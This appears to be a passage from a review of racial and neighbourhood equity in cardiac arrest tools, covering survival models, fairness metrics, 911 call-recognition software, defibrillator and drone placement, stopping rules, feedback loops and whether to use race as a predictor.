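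The team divided each region's actual survivors by the number the claims model expected. Of 205 regions, 101 did significantly worse than expected and 9 did better. Black people made up 17.3% of residents in the worse regions and 10.8% in the better ones, and Hispanic people made up 18.2% and 5.8%. The worse regions were also far larger, with an average of 2.9 million residents against 0.2 million. If the model were well calibrated nationally, the better and worse regions would roughly balance, so it must expect too many survivors overall, and the count of 101 is unreliable. The gap in racial makeup may also partly reflect differences between big cities and small places.

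Abbott, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Modeling of Social Determinants and Clinical Factors to Define Subphenotypes*, applied k-means clustering, which groups patients with similar records without using the outcome, to 27,028 Medicare patients who had left hospital alive. The group with the lowest area income (a median of $36,462) was 59.6% Black, and 53.8% of its members died within a year. The group with the highest area income ($54,375) was 89.8% White, and 49.9% died. Mortality was lowest, at 31.2%, in a group where nearly everyone had transferred between hospitals, which is only possible for patients who survive the first hours. Race and income were among the 28 features used to form the groups, so the results can't separate their effects. The clusters also make no predictions, so there is no accuracy to compare across racial groups.

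The table compares the prediction models.

| Model | Patients | Outcome | AUROC | Place, income or race as a predictor | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessulf and colleagues | 55,615 Swedish arrests | Alive at 30 days | 0.97 | Among the candidates, none in the top 20 | None |
| Sultanian and colleagues | The same arrests | Alive at 30 days | 0.94 | District removed | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,071 Taiwanese patients with ROSC | Good brain function | 0.96 | None | None |
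| Harford and colleagues, community model | 9,595 Chicago arrests | Good brain function | 0.88 | Crime, healthcare and economy of the area | Community areas |
| Abbott and colleagues, registry model | 6,592 linked CARES and Medicare records | Survival to discharge | 0.83 | Race and ethnicity | None |
| Abbott and colleagues, claims model | 202,406 Medicare patients | Survival to discharge | 0.78 | Race and ethnicity | Regions |
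| Ning and colleagues | 58,648 North American patients taken to hospital | ROSC | 0.69 for White patients | None | Racial groups |

### The one detailed check by race

The check by Ning and colleagues is the only detailed comparison by race found so far for this kind of model. *FairFML* (2024) used the same North American registry to predict brain function, but measured fairness between men and women. It used race only to divide patients into six artificial sites, to test training models without pooling records.

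Ning and colleagues' model gives each patient up to 100 points for six predictors: heart rhythm, response time, age, whether anyone witnessed the arrest, whether the crew gave adrenaline, and whether it gave any drug. Race is not one of them. A score above 51.5 predicts that the heart will restart.

The two drug predictors account for 71 of the 100 points. A patient gets 37 points for not receiving adrenaline and 34 for receiving any drug. Patients who received only drugs other than adrenaline therefore get all 71 points, those who received no drugs get 37, and those who received adrenaline get 34.

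| Drugs given | Patients | Points from drugs | Hearts that restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another drug but no adrenaline | 1,916 | 71 | 95.5% |
| No drug | 7,919 | 37 | 45.9% |
| Adrenaline | 48,813 | 34 | 38.8% |

Nearly every patient who received another drug but no adrenaline regained a pulse, probably because crews gave many of those drugs after the heart had restarted. If so, the model is partly inferring the outcome from the treatment record and could not make the same prediction before the crew acted.

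For the 83% of patients who got adrenaline, the prediction depends on the other predictors. A patient aged 35 or over with a shockable rhythm, whose collapse nobody saw, scores 34 + 13 + 5 = 52 if the ambulance arrives in 7 minutes, and the model predicts that the heart will restart. If the ambulance takes 9 minutes, the score is 50, and the model predicts that the heart won't restart. A group that waits longer for ambulances will therefore get negative predictions more often, even though race is not an input to the model.

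The table compares each group's results with those for White patients, and the predicted chance of ROSC with the actual rate.

| Group | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Predicted chance of ROSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.0 points lower | 4.2 points higher | Too high |
| Hispanic | 1.9 points lower | 1.2 points lower | Too high |
| Asian | 3.7 points lower | 2.9 points higher | Too low |
| Multiple or unknown race | 3.7 points higher | 0.8 points higher | Roughly right |

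Ning and colleagues saw no strong evidence of racial disparity when looking only at error rates. The test set had about 400 Black patients who regained a pulse, so chance could shift the difference in sensitivity by about 5 percentage points in either direction. For Asian patients, chance could shift either difference by about 10 points or more, so the true gaps could be large even though those in the table are small. Race was also missing or multiple for 63% of the cohort.

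The gaps were clearer on other measures. The PPV was notably lower for Black patients. The negative predictive value (NPV) was lower for Asian patients, so a prediction that the heart would not restart was wrong more often for them. The AUROC was lower for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for White patients, though the estimates for Hispanic and Asian patients were very uncertain.

### Why similar error rates give different predictive values

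The difference in base rates explains most of this pattern. In the full cohort, 45.2% of White patients and 33.0% of Black patients regained a pulse. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 35% in both groups, which are illustrative values that fit an AUROC of about 0.70.

Among 1,000 White patients, 452 regain a pulse, and the model correctly predicts 65% of them, or 294. Of the 548 who don't, it wrongly predicts a restart for 35%, or 192. The PPV is 294 / (294 + 192) = 60.5%. Among 1,000 Black patients, 330 regain a pulse and 670 don't, which gives about 215 correct and 235 wrong predictions of a restart, and a PPV of 47.8%. The general formula, where p is the base rate, is:

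PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

The same method gives the other predictive values.

| Group | Observed ROSC | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.6% | 72.4% | 56.7% |
| White | 45.2% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| Hispanic | 40.0% | 55.3% | 73.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 47.8% | 79.0% |

Although the model makes errors at the same rates in every row, Black patients have the lowest PPV and Asian patients the lowest NPV, as in the real check. Using the sensitivity (61%) and false positive rate (39.2%) measured for Black patients lowers their PPV further, to 43.4%. Of the 17-point PPV gap with White patients, about 13 points come from the difference in base rates and 4 from the difference in error rates.

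The gap can look larger or smaller depending on how an analyst presents it. Ning and colleagues' software highlights the range from 0.8 to 1.25 times the White value, a rule of thumb borrowed from American employment law. A PPV of 47.8% for Black patients is 0.79 times the 60.5% for White patients, so it would fall just outside the range even if error rates were identical. The software also reports how many positive predictions a model makes for each correct one, which is 1 divided by the PPV. This is 1.7 for White patients and 2.1 for Black patients, which seems a minor difference. In the real check, the largest difference in this number between any two groups was about one.

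### Equal error rates or equal predictive values

Rewriting the PPV formula in odds shows that this conflict is general:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (p / (1 − p)) × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the last term is the same for both. Their PPVs can then be equal only if their base rates are equal. The NPV has a matching formula:

(1 − NPV) / NPV = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate))

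When base rates differ, a model cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups. The exceptions are a perfect model, whose PPV and NPV are 100% in every group, and trivial models, such as one that never predicts that the heart will restart and therefore has no PPV to compare.

The model cannot satisfy both kinds of equality, and an audit that reports only one can make it look fair or unfair, depending on which one it reports. For the model's PPV among Black patients to match the 60.5% among White patients, its sensitivity among Black patients would have to be about 3.1 times its false positive rate, instead of 1.9 times. Without better predictors, it could reach that ratio only with a stricter threshold for Black patients, which would miss more of those whose hearts restart.

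Whether sensitivity or PPV matters more depends on how the prediction is used. Sensitivity would matter most if crews used it to decide when to stop resuscitation, because the main concern would be patients who could have regained a pulse but got a negative prediction. PPV would matter more if doctors used it to allocate a scarce treatment to patients likely to benefit.

### Should a model reproduce the gap?

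The model gave similar scores to every racial group, although the groups regained a pulse at different rates. Ning and colleagues ask whether developers should adjust such a model to capture those differences, or whether the differences reflect biases that the model should help reduce. They don't answer the question, which they say needs clinical input.

The argument for models reproducing the gap between racial groups is that their predictions would otherwise be less accurate. If the average prediction were the cohort's overall rate of 41.6% in every group, it would be about 9 points too high for Black patients and 17 too low for Asian patients. Hospitals planning beds and families asking what is likely to happen need accurate predictions. Adding race to a model is one way to correct these errors, though a group's average does little to explain why one patient's chance is low.

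Recalibration could harm Black patients if the corrected prediction guides care. If developers recalibrated the illustrative model to the Black base rate and kept the same probability threshold, it would identify about 39% of the Black patients whose hearts will restart, down from 65%, assuming scores in each group follow bell curves. It would also make fewer false predictions of a restart, and its probabilities would be more accurate. But if a positive prediction led to more effort, Black patients who could be saved would get less of it than White patients with the same heart rhythm and wait. Where poorer care caused the lower base rate, using the model this way would help keep it low.

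Ning and colleagues suggest that more data from underrepresented groups may improve the model. More data would make the estimates for Asian and Hispanic patients less uncertain, but outcomes in a larger sample would still reflect both how ill patients were and the care they received.

Part of the gap may also come from the choice of cohort, which included only patients whom crews took to hospital. Agencies in mostly Black and Hispanic areas stop resuscitation at the scene less often than those in mostly White areas (11.3% against 22.9% of patients who did not meet all four criteria for a hopeless case). If Black and White patients in this cohort differed as much, crews would have transported about 15% more Black patients than under the White pattern. If none of the extra patients regained a pulse, a ROSC rate of 45.2% would fall to 39.3%, a drop equal to about half of the gap. The real effect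 is probably smaller, since some of the extra patients would have regained a pulse. Repeating the check on everyone the crews treated, including those who died at the scene, would show how much of the gap remains.

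## Tools that steer care: emergency calls, defibrillator placement, and decisions to treat or stop

A survival model's wrong predictions can harm people only if someone acts on them. The tools in the table affect care more directly, because their output can change who gets help and how soon.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How a past disparity could pass through | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
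| Call recognition | Audio of the emergency call | An alert that this may be a cardiac arrest | More speech-recognition errors for accents and languages that were rare in the training calls | Apparently no error rates by accent or race, but missed arrests often involved language barriers |
| Incidence forecast | Weather, poverty, education, age and racial makeup of an area | Expected number of arrests per day | Arrests that crews never treated are missing from the counts | By region only |
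| Defibrillator and drone placement | Sites of past arrests, ambulance times | The best sites | The same missing arrests | Distance to a defibrillator by deprivation, in Britain |
| Angiography model | Registry record of an admitted patient | Whether the patient would get the procedure, and the likely outcome | The model copies doctors' past choices | By hospital only |
| Stopping rule | Witnesses, shocks, return of a pulse | Stop or continue | Slow or missing help makes a patient look hopeless | Apparently none |

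### Recognising a cardiac arrest from the call

Researchers in Copenhagen have studied call recognition in the most depth. Their tool uses a neural network to turn the audio of a call into text, and a classifier then estimates from the text the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. The tool updates the estimate every second, using everything said so far, and alerts the dispatcher if the probability passes a set threshold. It gives no reason for an alert (*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*). In a first study of 108,607 recorded calls, the tool recognised 84.1% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised about three quarters (*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*).

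Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested the tool in a randomised trial. From September 2018 to December 2019 it analysed live emergency calls. When it detected a possible arrest, it showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of cases and hid the alert in the rest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes in both groups.

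Across all the calls it analysed, the tool recognised 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, and its alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of dispatchers' own suspicions, so dispatchers who know this have some reason to wait for more evidence. The trial was also too small to detect a realistic gain. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a rise of 10 percentage points in recognition, which was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of arrests.

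The trial enrolled only calls that the tool had flagged, so its comparison excluded the arrests that the tool missed, about 170 of the 1,110 in the calls it analysed. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) later examined these misses. They commonly involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, and language barriers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026). Human dispatchers also find these calls difficult.

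Lee and colleagues reviewed 18 studies published between 2021 and August 2026. One, a Swedish evaluation of a system already in use, found that the software recognised 86% of arrests, at a median of 72 seconds into the call, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Eleven other studies developed new models, but none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked calibration. The studies reported callers' demographics and languages incompletely, so they don't show whether the models work equally well for everyone.

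Speech recognition is a likely source of inequality. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, the number of words the software substitutes, drops or wrongly inserts divided by the number of words spoken. In one study in the review, the best of three speech models had an error rate of 42%. In another, on simulated French emergency calls, OpenAI's general-purpose Whisper model had a rate of 35.8%. A different model had a rate of 24.8%, which fell to 16.1% after the researchers tuned it on the same kind of call. Populations missing from the tuning data could be left with the higher rate. Some errors also matter more than others. If the software drops "not" from "he's not breathing", the classifier receives the opposite of what the caller said.

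A tool that works less well for one group may still help that group. Suppose dispatchers recognise 80% of arrests when the caller is fluent and 60% when the caller has limited English. Software catches half of the arrests they miss in the first group and a quarter in the second. If dispatchers act on every alert, recognition rises to 90% and 70%. Both groups gain 10 points and the gap stays at 20, but arrests reported by callers with limited English go from twice to three times as likely to be missed. The result would be worse if dispatchers took the absence of an alert as reassurance, because the software misses a larger share of arrests when the caller has limited English.

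The only other randomised trial in the review tested a model that ranks lower-priority patients by risk when ambulances are scarce. Dispatchers with the model sent the ambulance to the right patient first in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% without it, though Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. Researchers have tested large language models only on written or simulated cases. GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics on 76.5% of scenarios, and on 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. This agreement measures how well a model reproduces professional judgment, including any bias in it.

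Some tools steer callers away from an ambulance. Since December 2023, software from the Copenhagen company Corti has analysed every 911 medical call in Seattle and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed the practice in June 2026. The fire department had neither told the public nor put the software through a review under the city's surveillance ordinance (Constantin, 2026, *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*). The project had begun as a test of cardiac arrest detection (EMS1, 2026, *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*).

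A false alert does less harm in Copenhagen than in Seattle. If Copenhagen's dispatchers had acted on every false alert, the city would have sent 2.7% more ambulances. In Seattle, a mistaken prompt could send someone who needs an ambulance to a nurse on the telephone. A city technology officer warned the fire department in 2019 that the software could introduce bias by accent, disability and race, and the department did not address the warning before the software went live (EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026)). The department's medical director credits the software with an increase in nurse-line transfers, GeekWire reports. But the city no longer tracks ambulance waits for patients in these lower-level categories, according to EMS1, so it cannot tell whether some groups of callers wait longer.

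Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter co-written by a computational linguist, argues that speech software needs testing on every accent and language variety that callers use. Few 911 centres have published such tests, yet a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey (2026), in *Survey*). Respondents wanted to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, all of which depend on speech recognition.

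### Forecasting where arrests will happen

The forecasting model in the CARES annual report estimates how many arrests an area will have each day. A team led by the University of Michigan built it from more than 190,000 arrests between 2013 and 2017 and tested it on more than 140,000 from 2018 and 2019 (Sen, *Extreme temperature changes increase number of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests, model finds*). The team used invariant causal prediction, which keeps only predictors whose link with the number of arrests stays stable across settings. This left 17, including temperature and humidity. CARES lists poverty first among the main predictors other than weather, followed by education, racial composition and median age.

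Poverty and race affect care differently in an incidence forecast than in a survival model. Living in a poor neighbourhood lowers a patient's predicted chance of survival, which could discourage effort, but it raises the expected number of arrests in an incidence forecast, which attracts ambulances and training. Leaving race out could therefore make the forecast worse for Black neighbourhoods, where arrests are about twice as common. Even a stable link between these variables and arrests doesn't prove cause, and according to CARES, they may stand in for chronic disease, access to care and resilience to heat and cold.

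The registry undercounts arrests in places where people call late, which could disadvantage the same neighbourhoods. The forecast was also slightly less accurate in areas outside the registry, where the developers had to extrapolate. If those areas are poorer or have weaker services than participating areas, the forecast is least certain where extra planning would help most.

Daily forecasts also have limited use for a single agency. At the 2025 rate of 79.9 treated arrests per 100,000 people, a county of 500,000 has about 400 a year, or 1.1 a day. A 20% higher risk would raise the expected number for a day to only 1.3, and a third of ordinary days have no arrests. The forecasts are more useful to a state or large region, or for choosing where to teach CPR over several years.

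### Placing defibrillators and drones

Most placement methods solve what mathematicians call a maximal coverage problem. The planner divides a city into small places, counts the past arrests aⱼ in each place j, and chooses sites for a fixed number of defibrillators so as to maximise:

coverage = Σ aⱼ · cⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if at least one defibrillator is close enough to place j and 0 if not. *Spatial equity in the allocation of lifesaving resources* (2026) summarises several such studies. In Switzerland, adding 40 defibrillators and moving 17 others would have raised the share of arrests covered from 7.5% to 17.6%. In a Brazilian simulation, 100 well-placed devices cut the median time to defibrillation from 11.6 to 5.3 minutes. These calculations assume that somebody fetches the device, but in South Korea people use only 0.38% of installed defibrillators in a year.

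The sum counts every recorded arrest equally, so it favours dense areas with many of them. In this invented example, a city has three defibrillators to place.

| Possible site | Recorded arrests within reach |
|---|---|
| Central station | 10 |
| Shopping street | 9 |
| Office district | 8 |
| Community centre in a poorer district | 6 |
| School in the same district | 5 |

The best plan uses the first three sites and covers 27 arrests, none of them in the poorer district. If the city adds an equity goal of at least one device in that district, the best plan replaces the office district with the community centre and covers 25 arrests, a loss of two, or 7%. Suppose the records include only six of the nine arrests near the community centre, because the other three patients were found too late to treat. Counting all nine, the plan with the equity goal covers 28 arrests and the original plan still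 covers 27. The apparent loss came from the missing records, although a defibrillator would help those three patients only if someone found them sooner.

Real cities differ, and none of the placement studies summarised here reports how much coverage is lost by pursuing an equity goal. The evidence for a gap in access is better. In Great Britain, people in the most deprived neighbourhoods lived 99 to 317 metres farther from a defibrillator available around the clock. At a running speed of 3 metres a second, that adds between one and three and a half minutes to the round trip. Arrests also happen where people are during the day, which home addresses don't show. A study in Washington, D.C., used mobile phone data to follow the population hour by hour.

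Drones can take a defibrillator to people who live far from one. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* (2026) reports results from real calls in Sweden and Denmark. Around Gothenburg, drones flew to 55 suspected arrests and arrived before the ambulance in 67%, with a median lead of 3 minutes 14 seconds. In Aalborg, drones completed all 16 deliveries but took a median of 4 minutes 47 seconds, against 3 minutes 25 seconds for ambulances. *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a simulation around Stockholm in which the drone would have beaten the ambulance in 32% of urban arrests, saving 1.5 minutes, and in 93% of rural ones, saving 19 minutes.

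Planners who choose bases for defibrillator drones by minutes saved will choose mostly rural areas. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (2026) found that most trials avoid city centres, partly because of airspace rules. Rural bases could help poor rural Americans, who wait longest for ambulances. They would do little for Black and Hispanic patients in cities, where the ambulance may be only minutes away and the larger problem is that no bystander starts CPR.

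Drone delivery also depends on the dispatcher recognising the arrest, so a call slowed by a language barrier delays the defibrillator too. Somebody at the scene then has to attach it. In Sweden, bystanders attached 27% of drone-delivered defibrillators, and 50% after dispatchers had extra training. *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* (2026) warns that programmes relying on community volunteers need smartphones, network coverage and enough volunteers nearby, and that deprived areas may lack all three.

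Some planners would launch a drone only if a model predicts that the ambulance will be slow. In one simulation that Lee and colleagues reviewed, this cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes with up to 30% fewer flights. Under this approach, neighbourhoods with a record of slow ambulances get more help. The remaining risk is that the records omit some delays, such as the minutes a crew spends climbing stairs after the ambulance stops.

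### Copying decisions and estimating benefit

Harford and colleagues state in their abstract that 18.3% of Chicago patients who did not have coronary angiography should have had it, and that 30.1% of those would have done better. The detailed results differ slightly. The network retrained on the best five hospitals selected 33 of 175 untreated patients at the worst five and 23 of 122 at the middle five, 18.9% in each case. It predicted a better outcome for 10 of the 33 and 5 of the 23, so the 30.1% describes only the worst hospitals. The abstract gives an interval of 16.4% to 20.2% around the 18.3%, but with 297 patients, chance alone would give a range of about 14% to 23%.

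The word "should" is a bigger problem than the decimals. The network learned to answer one question: given this record, how likely is it that these hospitals would perform angiography? A doctor needs the answer to another:

benefit(x) = P(good outcome if treated | x) − P(good outcome if not treated | x)

Nobody observes both terms for the same patient. We can estimate them from past records only if patients with the same record x were alike in every way that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and if some of them were treated and others not. CARES data don't meet the first condition because they omit ST elevation, the electrocardiogram sign of a blocked artery and the strongest reason for the procedure. They also omit other illnesses, such as cancer and kidney failure, that make doctors less likely to do it.

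In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with identical registry records, 20 have a blocked artery that shows on the electrocardiogram. A good hospital performs angiography on those 20, and 12 survive, though 8 would have survived without it. Of the other 80, whom angiography would not have helped, 24 survive. Survival is 60% with angiography and 30% without, so a model trained on these records would estimate a gain of 30 percentage points. The true gain is 20 points for patients with a blocked artery and zero for everyone else. At a second hospital that also treats all its patients with blocked arteries, the model would predict a 30-point gain for untreated patients, whom angiography would not help.

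Two of Harford's results fit this explanation. The retrained network did not predict a worse outcome for any of the 56 patients it selected, as expected if it had learned that angiography goes with a good prognosis. It also predicted the best hospitals' choices almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) but did poorly on the middle hospitals (0.66) and the worst (0.64). The best and worst hospitals used angiography equally often, so they differed in whom they chose. The worst hospitals may have chosen badly, or their doctors may have seen electrocardiograms that the network did not have.

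Models trained to copy clinicians' decisions can repeat unequal treatment. A model trained on every hospital's decisions in a region where Black patients received fewer artery-opening procedures would recommend fewer for them. Training only on the best hospitals' decisions reduces that risk, but Harford and colleagues ranked hospitals by raw outcomes, without adjusting for differences between their patients. A hospital could therefore rank among the best because its patients had received prompt bystander CPR before they arrived. Harford and colleagues suggest that ambulance systems could use such models to decide which hospitals to prefer, and an unadjusted ranking would then affect where patients are taken.

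### Rules for stopping

Under the basic termination-of-resuscitation rule, a crew may consider stopping if no 911 responder witnessed the arrest, nobody has given a shock, and the heart has not restarted (Husain, Chalek and colleagues, 2025, *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit*). A stricter version also requires that no bystander saw the collapse or gave CPR. Neither version includes race, income or neighbourhood, but several of the criteria depend on the help a patient received.

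Figures from Hewlett and colleagues suggest how unevenly the stricter version would fall. Their data cover adults whose hearts stopped before the ambulance arrived.

| | Least vulnerable quarter of neighbourhoods | Most vulnerable quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody witnessed the collapse | 56.0% | 60.4% |
| No bystander CPR | 61.2% | 65.6% |
| First rhythm not shockable | 79.4% | 85.3% |
| All three, if they were unrelated | 27% | 34% |

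The last row is a rough estimate, because the three criteria are related and some patients regain a pulse later. It suggests that about a quarter more patients in the most vulnerable neighbourhoods would meet the criteria. Part of that difference is due to illness and part to a lack of help, and a crew applying the rule cannot separate the two.

There appears to be no published test of whether a stopping rule's accuracy differs by race or neighbourhood. *Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2024 review of 43 studies, found only low-certainty evidence on the rules in general. The three-criterion rule, often called the universal rule, performed best, but the reviewers thought it might be unsuitable where crews transport few patients and more than 8% survive. Average survival in the United States is 10.5%, above that threshold.

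Doctors usually call treatment futile when the chance of success is below 1%, so whether a rule for stopping treatment meets that limit depends partly on overall survival. Suppose a rule selects half of the patients who will die and 4% of those who could live. With 5% survival, 1,000 patients include 50 who could live, and the rule selects 2 of them along with 475 who will die, an error rate of 0.4%. With 12% survival, it selects about 5 who could live and 440 who will die, an error rate of 1.1%, which is over the limit. The rule selects the same share of patients who could live in both places, but its error rate is lower where survival is lower, even if survival is low because care is poor. A check by race that used only the 1% limit could therefore approve the rule for the group that receives worse care.

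The rules probably affect fewer patients than they could, because crews often don't follow them. In the comparison of ambulance agencies, the typical agency stopped resuscitation at the scene for fewer than one in six patients who met all four criteria for a hopeless case.

Machine learning could replace these criteria with a probability. *A Machine Learning Prediction Model for Non-cardiogenic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Karatsu, Hirano and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 29,304 Japanese patients with a non-shockable rhythm and tested on 29,550 from the following year. The model's 11 predictors include bystander CPR and two ambulance times. Its predictions of a poor outcome, meaning death or severe disability after a month, were right 99.7% of the time, and the paper proposes it as a basis for deciding when to stop treatment.

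That figure is less impressive than it sounds because 98.8% of the patients had a poor outcome. The model correctly identified 74.1% of the 351 patients in the test year who did well, but it would have advised stopping treatment for the other 91 or so. Its most important predictor by far was whether the heart had restarted before hospital, which crews know without a model. Another predictor, the time to reach hospital, isn't known when a crew is deciding whether to leave the scene. Karatsu and colleagues did not test the model outside Japan and say this still needs to be done.

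In hospital, the equivalent decision is whether to withdraw life support from a comatose patient, and models that predict brain recovery could inform it. Developers train these models on recorded outcomes, which include deaths that occurred because doctors judged recovery hopeless and withdrew life support.

### The self-fulfilling loop

A feedback loop starts when a model gives a patient a low chance of survival, the crew or doctor stops treatment because of it, and the patient dies. The registry then records a death that matches the prediction, and developers use that record to train the next version.

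Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 6% would survive if crews always continued resuscitation. In the past, crews stopped early more often in group B. All patients die when crews stop early. The model can distinguish the groups, perhaps by postcode or ambulance agency, and it recommends stopping when predicted survival is below 4%. Crews follow its recommendation nine times in ten.

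| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival if crews always continued | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Crews stopped early, before the model | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded survival, and the first model's prediction | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Advice | Continue | Stop |
| Crews stop early, with the model | 10% | 90% |
| Recorded survival, and the second model's prediction | 5.4% | 0.6% |

Survivors rise from 48 to 54 in group A and fall from 30 to 6 in group B. The recorded gap grows from 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, although the groups were identical throughout. As in the earlier example of crews acting on low predictions, the first model's AUROC rises on the new records, here from 0.56 to 0.71. Recalibrating the model would make things worse by lowering group B's prediction from 3.0% to 0.6%.

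Agencies in mostly Black and Hispanic areas stop resuscitation at the scene less often. After cardiac arrests inside hospitals, doctors also enter early do-not-resuscitate orders less often for Black, Hispanic and Native American patients than for White patients (Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders*). A feedback loop that began with these decisions could make survival predictions too low for White patients. But late CPR or a weaker hospital can also start the loop by lowering recorded survival, and Black and Hispanic patients face those disadvantages more often.

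The feedback loop is stronger when people follow the model's advice more closely. Copenhagen's dispatchers mostly did not change what they did when the software alerted them. Similarly, a model that advises crews when to stop resuscitation would do little harm to patients or to later data if crews ignored it. Crews may be more likely to follow advice that confirms what they already suspect when tired than dispatchers are to act on an alert that interrupts a call, but there is little evidence either way.

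Japanese records partly avoid this loop because ambulance crews there may not stop resuscitation in the field (Goto, Funada and colleagues, 2022, *Termination-of-resuscitation rule in the emergency department*). The records therefore show what happens to many patients whom an American crew would have pronounced dead at the scene. That makes them a better test of field-stopping rules, though American patients and hospitals differ. The problem remains in the hospital, where doctors can still stop treatment. Goto's team designed its rule for that decision, and wherever emergency departments adopt it, the deaths of patients whose doctors stop on its advice will enter the registry as evidence that the rule was correct.

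## Choosing what to predict and which variables to use

In the invented example of two equally healthy groups, a more accurate model can lead to worse care. Suppose a hospital offers an intensive treatment to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 12%. The race-blind model predicts 12.7% for everyone who received bystander CPR, so all 859 qualify. If developers recalibrate it by race, it predicts the true rates, which are 14% for White patients and 11% for Black or Hispanic patients. The 474 White patients still qualify, but the 385 Black or Hispanic patients don't, because people in their group had weaker compressions or went to a worse hospital. If the treatment adds 5 percentage points to anyone's chance of survival, about 19 of the 385 die who would have survived with it.

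Leaving race out doesn't solve the problem, because the 12.7% is an average that depends on who is in the data. If White patients made up only a fifth of those who received CPR, the average would be 11.6% and nobody would qualify.

The meaning of the 11% also depends on when the poor care happens. If the cause is weak compressions, the brain is already injured by the time the patient reaches hospital, so 11% is a fair estimate of what will happen from then on. If the cause is a worse hospital, the poor care is still to come, and 11% is partly a forecast of the hospital's own shortcomings, which better care could change.

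### Race as a predictor

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026). The main argument for including it is calibration, since a model without race can overestimate risk for some groups and underestimate it for others. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) tested this with diabetes models built from 477,558 patients' records. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian and Black patients. Asian patients benefited less from it because it missed more of those who went on to develop diabetes.

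Including race in a model can also compensate for records that are less informative for one group. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research that found this for family history. The same may be true of bystander CPR. Recorded bystander CPR is associated with a much smaller gain in survival for Black patients than for White patients, so a model that gives it the same weight in both groups will misjudge survival for both.

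The argument against including race as a predictor is that the model can learn unequal treatment and reproduce it in its predictions. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department to build two nearly identical models, one with race and one without. Doctors there had admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. Adding race barely changed the AUROC (0.838 to 0.839), but it lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. Of the Black patients whom doctors had admitted, the model with race identified 43.2% and the model without it identified 53.5%. It isn't clear from the data how much of the difference in admissions came from differences in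 need.

A race term can help or harm a group, depending on whether it raises or lowers that group's predictions and how doctors act on a high prediction.

| Tool | Effect of including race on Black patients' results | Likely effect on their care |
|---|---|---|
| Older kidney function equations | Kidneys look healthier | Later referral for a transplant |
| Older heart-risk equations | Higher risk of disease | More preventive treatment |
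| Boston admission model | Lower chance of admission | Fewer patients flagged for a bed |
| Cardiac arrest survival model | Lower chance of survival | Less treatment, if treatment requires a good chance |

Cardiac arrest therefore resembles the kidney case more than the heart-risk case. American transplant rules have required a race-free equation for estimating kidney function since July 2022 (*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). However, *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* raises the concern that lower estimates of kidney function could lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy or keep them out of drug trials.

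In March 2026, new American guidelines replaced the older heart-risk equations with the PREVENT equations, which leave race out. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen writes that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed. PREVENT was well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups in a test on more than 361,000 patients (*Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*). But it also uses newer data and adds kidney function, so the improvement may not come from dropping race. The test does show that a model can do without race if it has better predictors to replace it.

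Some developers still find that they need race as a predictor. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports cardiovascular events in 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients. Most of that gap disappears once the model includes other predictors, but dropping race would still lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about 3 percentage points.

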